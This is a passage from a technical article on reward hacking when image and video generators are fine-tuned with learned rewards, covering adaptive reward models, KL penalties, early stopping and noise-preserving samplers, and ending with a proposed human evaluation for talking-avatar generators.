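| HPS reward | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |

Realism rose well above its starting value, but about 70% of the gain in attractiveness disappeared. This trade-off is good if the extra attractiveness came from oversaturated colours.

The experiment used images only, so an avatar version would need to examine sequences too. A fixed detector also becomes another target for exploitation.

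### Rewards that change with the generator

Another approach retrains the reward model on the generator's latest output, so that the generator doesn't keep getting high scores by exploiting a newly discovered flaw. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for images. Its reward model learns to score a set of target images high and the generator's own images low. The targets were images from another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than photographs.

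With PickScore, a model of human preferences, the team updated the reward only when generated images outscored the target images on average, which they saw as a sign of possible hacking. Ordinary Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and the adversarial version raised it to 22.78. Although these scores were nearly equal, people preferred the adversarial version's picture quality in 70% of comparisons.

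The remedy was incomplete. Picture quality was still worse than the starting model's, and generated images outscored the targets throughout training, a warning sign of reward hacking. Replacing PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a general image-recognition network, gave better results. People then preferred the trained generator to the starting model on quality, attractiveness and agreement with the prompt.

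Su and colleagues tested a video reward model that keeps changing as the generator trains. *CoRe* updates the reward model's scoring layers ten times for every generator update, using generated videos and both good and poor real videos. The poor real videos matter because a reward model trained only to separate real from generated footage could succeed by detecting compression or camera noise.

CoRe also stops rewarding a generated video once its score matches that of a real video with the same prompt:

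$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; r_{\text{real}} - r_{\text{gen}})$$

If the real video scores 0.2 and the generated one −0.3, the loss is 0.5. If the generated one scores 0.4, the loss is zero, and raising the score further brings no benefit. Another term pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one, and training still includes the ordinary flow-matching loss.

Updating the reward without these limits only postponed the collapse:

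| Training | Updates | Videos with clear movement | Picture quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 68% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Changing reward, fixed target score | 300 | 90% | 63.8 | 95.6 |
| Changing reward, fixed target score | 750 | 19% | 62.1 | 97.5 |
| CoRe | 600 | 87% | 64.4 | 92.9 |

CoRe preserved movement but lost about 3.5 points on both picture quality and subject consistency. The loss in picture quality may be larger, since the paper's appendix lists scores of only 61.2 and 61.5 for two 600-update runs of the method. Su and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to larger movements, which the generator copies from the matched real videos. In a talking avatar, the same drop could mean that the face is drifting, so facial identity would need a separate check.

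The full run took only about eight GPU-hours, but the model had 1.3 billion parameters and there was no human evaluation. *SHIFT* (2026), which aims to improve movement in video, also combines fine-tuning with adversarial updates to the reward.

### Limits on how far training goes

The KL penalty leaves the score alone and limits the training instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the usual pattern: a higher score goes with better quality early in training, but strong optimisation later separates the two. A simple invented curve shows the trade. Let $d$ be the distance from the starting model, $s$ the training score and $h$ the human rating:

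$$s(d) = 3 + 0.6d - 0.05d^2, \qquad h(d) = 3 + 0.6d - 0.1d^2$$

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | 3.00 | 3.55 | 4.00 | 4.35 | 4.60 | 4.75 | 4.80 |
| Human rating | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.50 | 3.00 |

A strong penalty that holds the generator at distance 1 gives up almost half of the possible improvement. At distance 6, the score is at its highest, but people like the videos no better than at the start. The best penalty stops the generator near distance 3, where the human rating peaks at 3.9. A more accurate score could raise that peak, but a different penalty could not. If the gap between the score and human rating curves were half as large, the human rating would peak at 4.2, at distance 4.

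When Mao and colleagues added the penalty to Flow-GRPO, the generator kept only an eighth of its gain in PickScore and two thirds of its gain in text accuracy. In the original Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalty did not reduce the gain on GenEval. The loss therefore depends on the reward and on the penalty's strength, as IPRO's results also showed.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty mainly slows reward hacking. Once runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. This may be because the ideal solution from the first section depends only on the reward and the starting model. A real improvement and a false one that earn the same reward therefore become more probable by the same factor, and a stronger penalty shrinks that factor equally for both.

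Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe two more selective limits. GARDO adds penalties where the reward model is uncertain, and DDRL penalises the generator for giving low probability to what is common in real data. For an avatar, DDRL's penalty could discourage the generator from dropping laughter or turned heads, provided the data contain enough of them. DDRL's developers tested it with over a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations.

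Early stopping needs no change to the loss, but the developer has to know when human ratings peak. The window for stopping can be short. In one of Su and colleagues' runs with a changing reward and a fixed target score, 71% of videos had clear movement at update 400 and 17% at update 450. Having people rate videos every 50 updates would be expensive, since telling a 55% win rate from an even split takes roughly 400 independent answers. The developer can use an inexpensive measure of movement at every checkpoint to decide when to ask for human ratings.

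### Less noise for the reward model to misread

GRPO's random sampler causes a problem of its own, because it can leave grain in the videos that the reward model scores. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, calculated how much. After a step from $t$ to $t - \Delta t$, the noise level should be $t - \Delta t$, but the usual sampler produces:

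$$\sqrt{(t-\Delta t)^2 + \frac{(\sigma_t \Delta t)^2}{t} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}{2t}\right)^2}$$

The excess noise vanishes as steps become very small, but GRPO saves computation by using few, large steps. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, a final random step from $t = 0.1$ to $0$ would leave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in a latent that should have none. Wang and Yu found that leftover noise makes preference models score and rank images inaccurately. Liu, He and Li add that a reward model may treat the grain as texture, and training could then encourage it.

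The corrected sampler mixes the estimated clean latent $\hat x_0$, the estimated noise $\hat x_1$ and fresh noise $\epsilon$ in fixed proportions:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = (1-t+\Delta t)\,\hat x_0 + (t-\Delta t)\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\hat x_1 + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\epsilon\right]$$

The setting $\eta$ controls how much of the noise is fresh. Since the squares of the sine and cosine add up to one, the total noise level is always $t - \Delta t$, and the last step leaves no noise. The change adds almost no computation, and *MixGRPO* (2025) adopted it to avoid grainy samples.

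In Wang and Yu's tests on images, preference rewards rose faster and further with the corrected sampler, while rewards based on object detection or text recognition rose faster but ended at similar levels. The scores therefore became easier to improve, but showing that reward hacking decreased would require human ratings of generators that had reached the same reward.

### Independent checks

Any of these remedies can fail, so the developer needs measurements that training hasn't influenced. Using many measurements doesn't help if they share a weakness. At update 750 of the run in the CoRe table, four of six VBench scores were higher than the starting model's, although only 14 of 72 videos had clear movement. Likewise, a second face-recognition network can miss a frozen expression that ArcFace also misses.

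The natural target for an avatar's measured movement is the same person's movement in real recordings. Measuring variety requires several videos of each person.

The human comparisons should come from people who didn't label the training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. A test also stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose checkpoints, so the final test needs people and recordings that weren't involved in that choice.

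### A test for an avatar rewarded for face similarity

Suppose a developer has trained a talking-avatar generator on ArcFace similarity. A small but useful test could work as follows:

1. Recruit 50 people who aren't in the training data. Each records one clip as reference footage and two more in other settings, with at least one laugh and one turned head. The sound from those two clips drives the avatars.
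2. Make every video with the rewarded generator and with a control that had the same amount of extra training on the ordinary loss. The control separates the effect of the reward from the effect of further training.
3. Measure ArcFace similarity to the reference footage. Use a different face-recognition network to measure similarity to the real recording of the same speech.
4. Measure the range of head angles and expressions in each avatar and divide it by the range in the real recording. A ratio of 1 means that they match. Also check whether two avatars of one person differ as much as that person's two real clips do.
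5. Show each pair to four acquaintances of the person, without saying which generator made which video. Ask which is more like the person and, separately, which moves more naturally.
6. Add some pairs in which one avatar has a deliberately frozen face. If acquaintances don't reject it, the test can't detect the most likely form of hacking.

The result that would reveal hacking is a rise in ArcFace similarity while acquaintances find the rewarded avatar no more like the person, or less. The movement ratio helps to explain how it happened:

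| ArcFace similarity | Rewarded avatar chosen for likeness | Movement ratio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Clearly more than half the time | Stays near 1 | Real improvement |
| Rises | Clearly more than half the time | Falls | Better likeness at the expense of movement |
| Rises | Half the time or less | Falls | Hacking through a stiffer face |
| Rises | Half the time or less | Stays near 1 | Hacking by another route, such as copied expressions |

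Testing fifty people, with two clips of each person and four acquaintances judging each clip, gives 400 answers on likeness. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if the answers were independent, and about 14 if all the answers about the same person agreed. With a result near 50%, there could still be a small real improvement, so the developer would need to test more people before calling it hacking. A result of 30% would leave little doubt that it was hacking.
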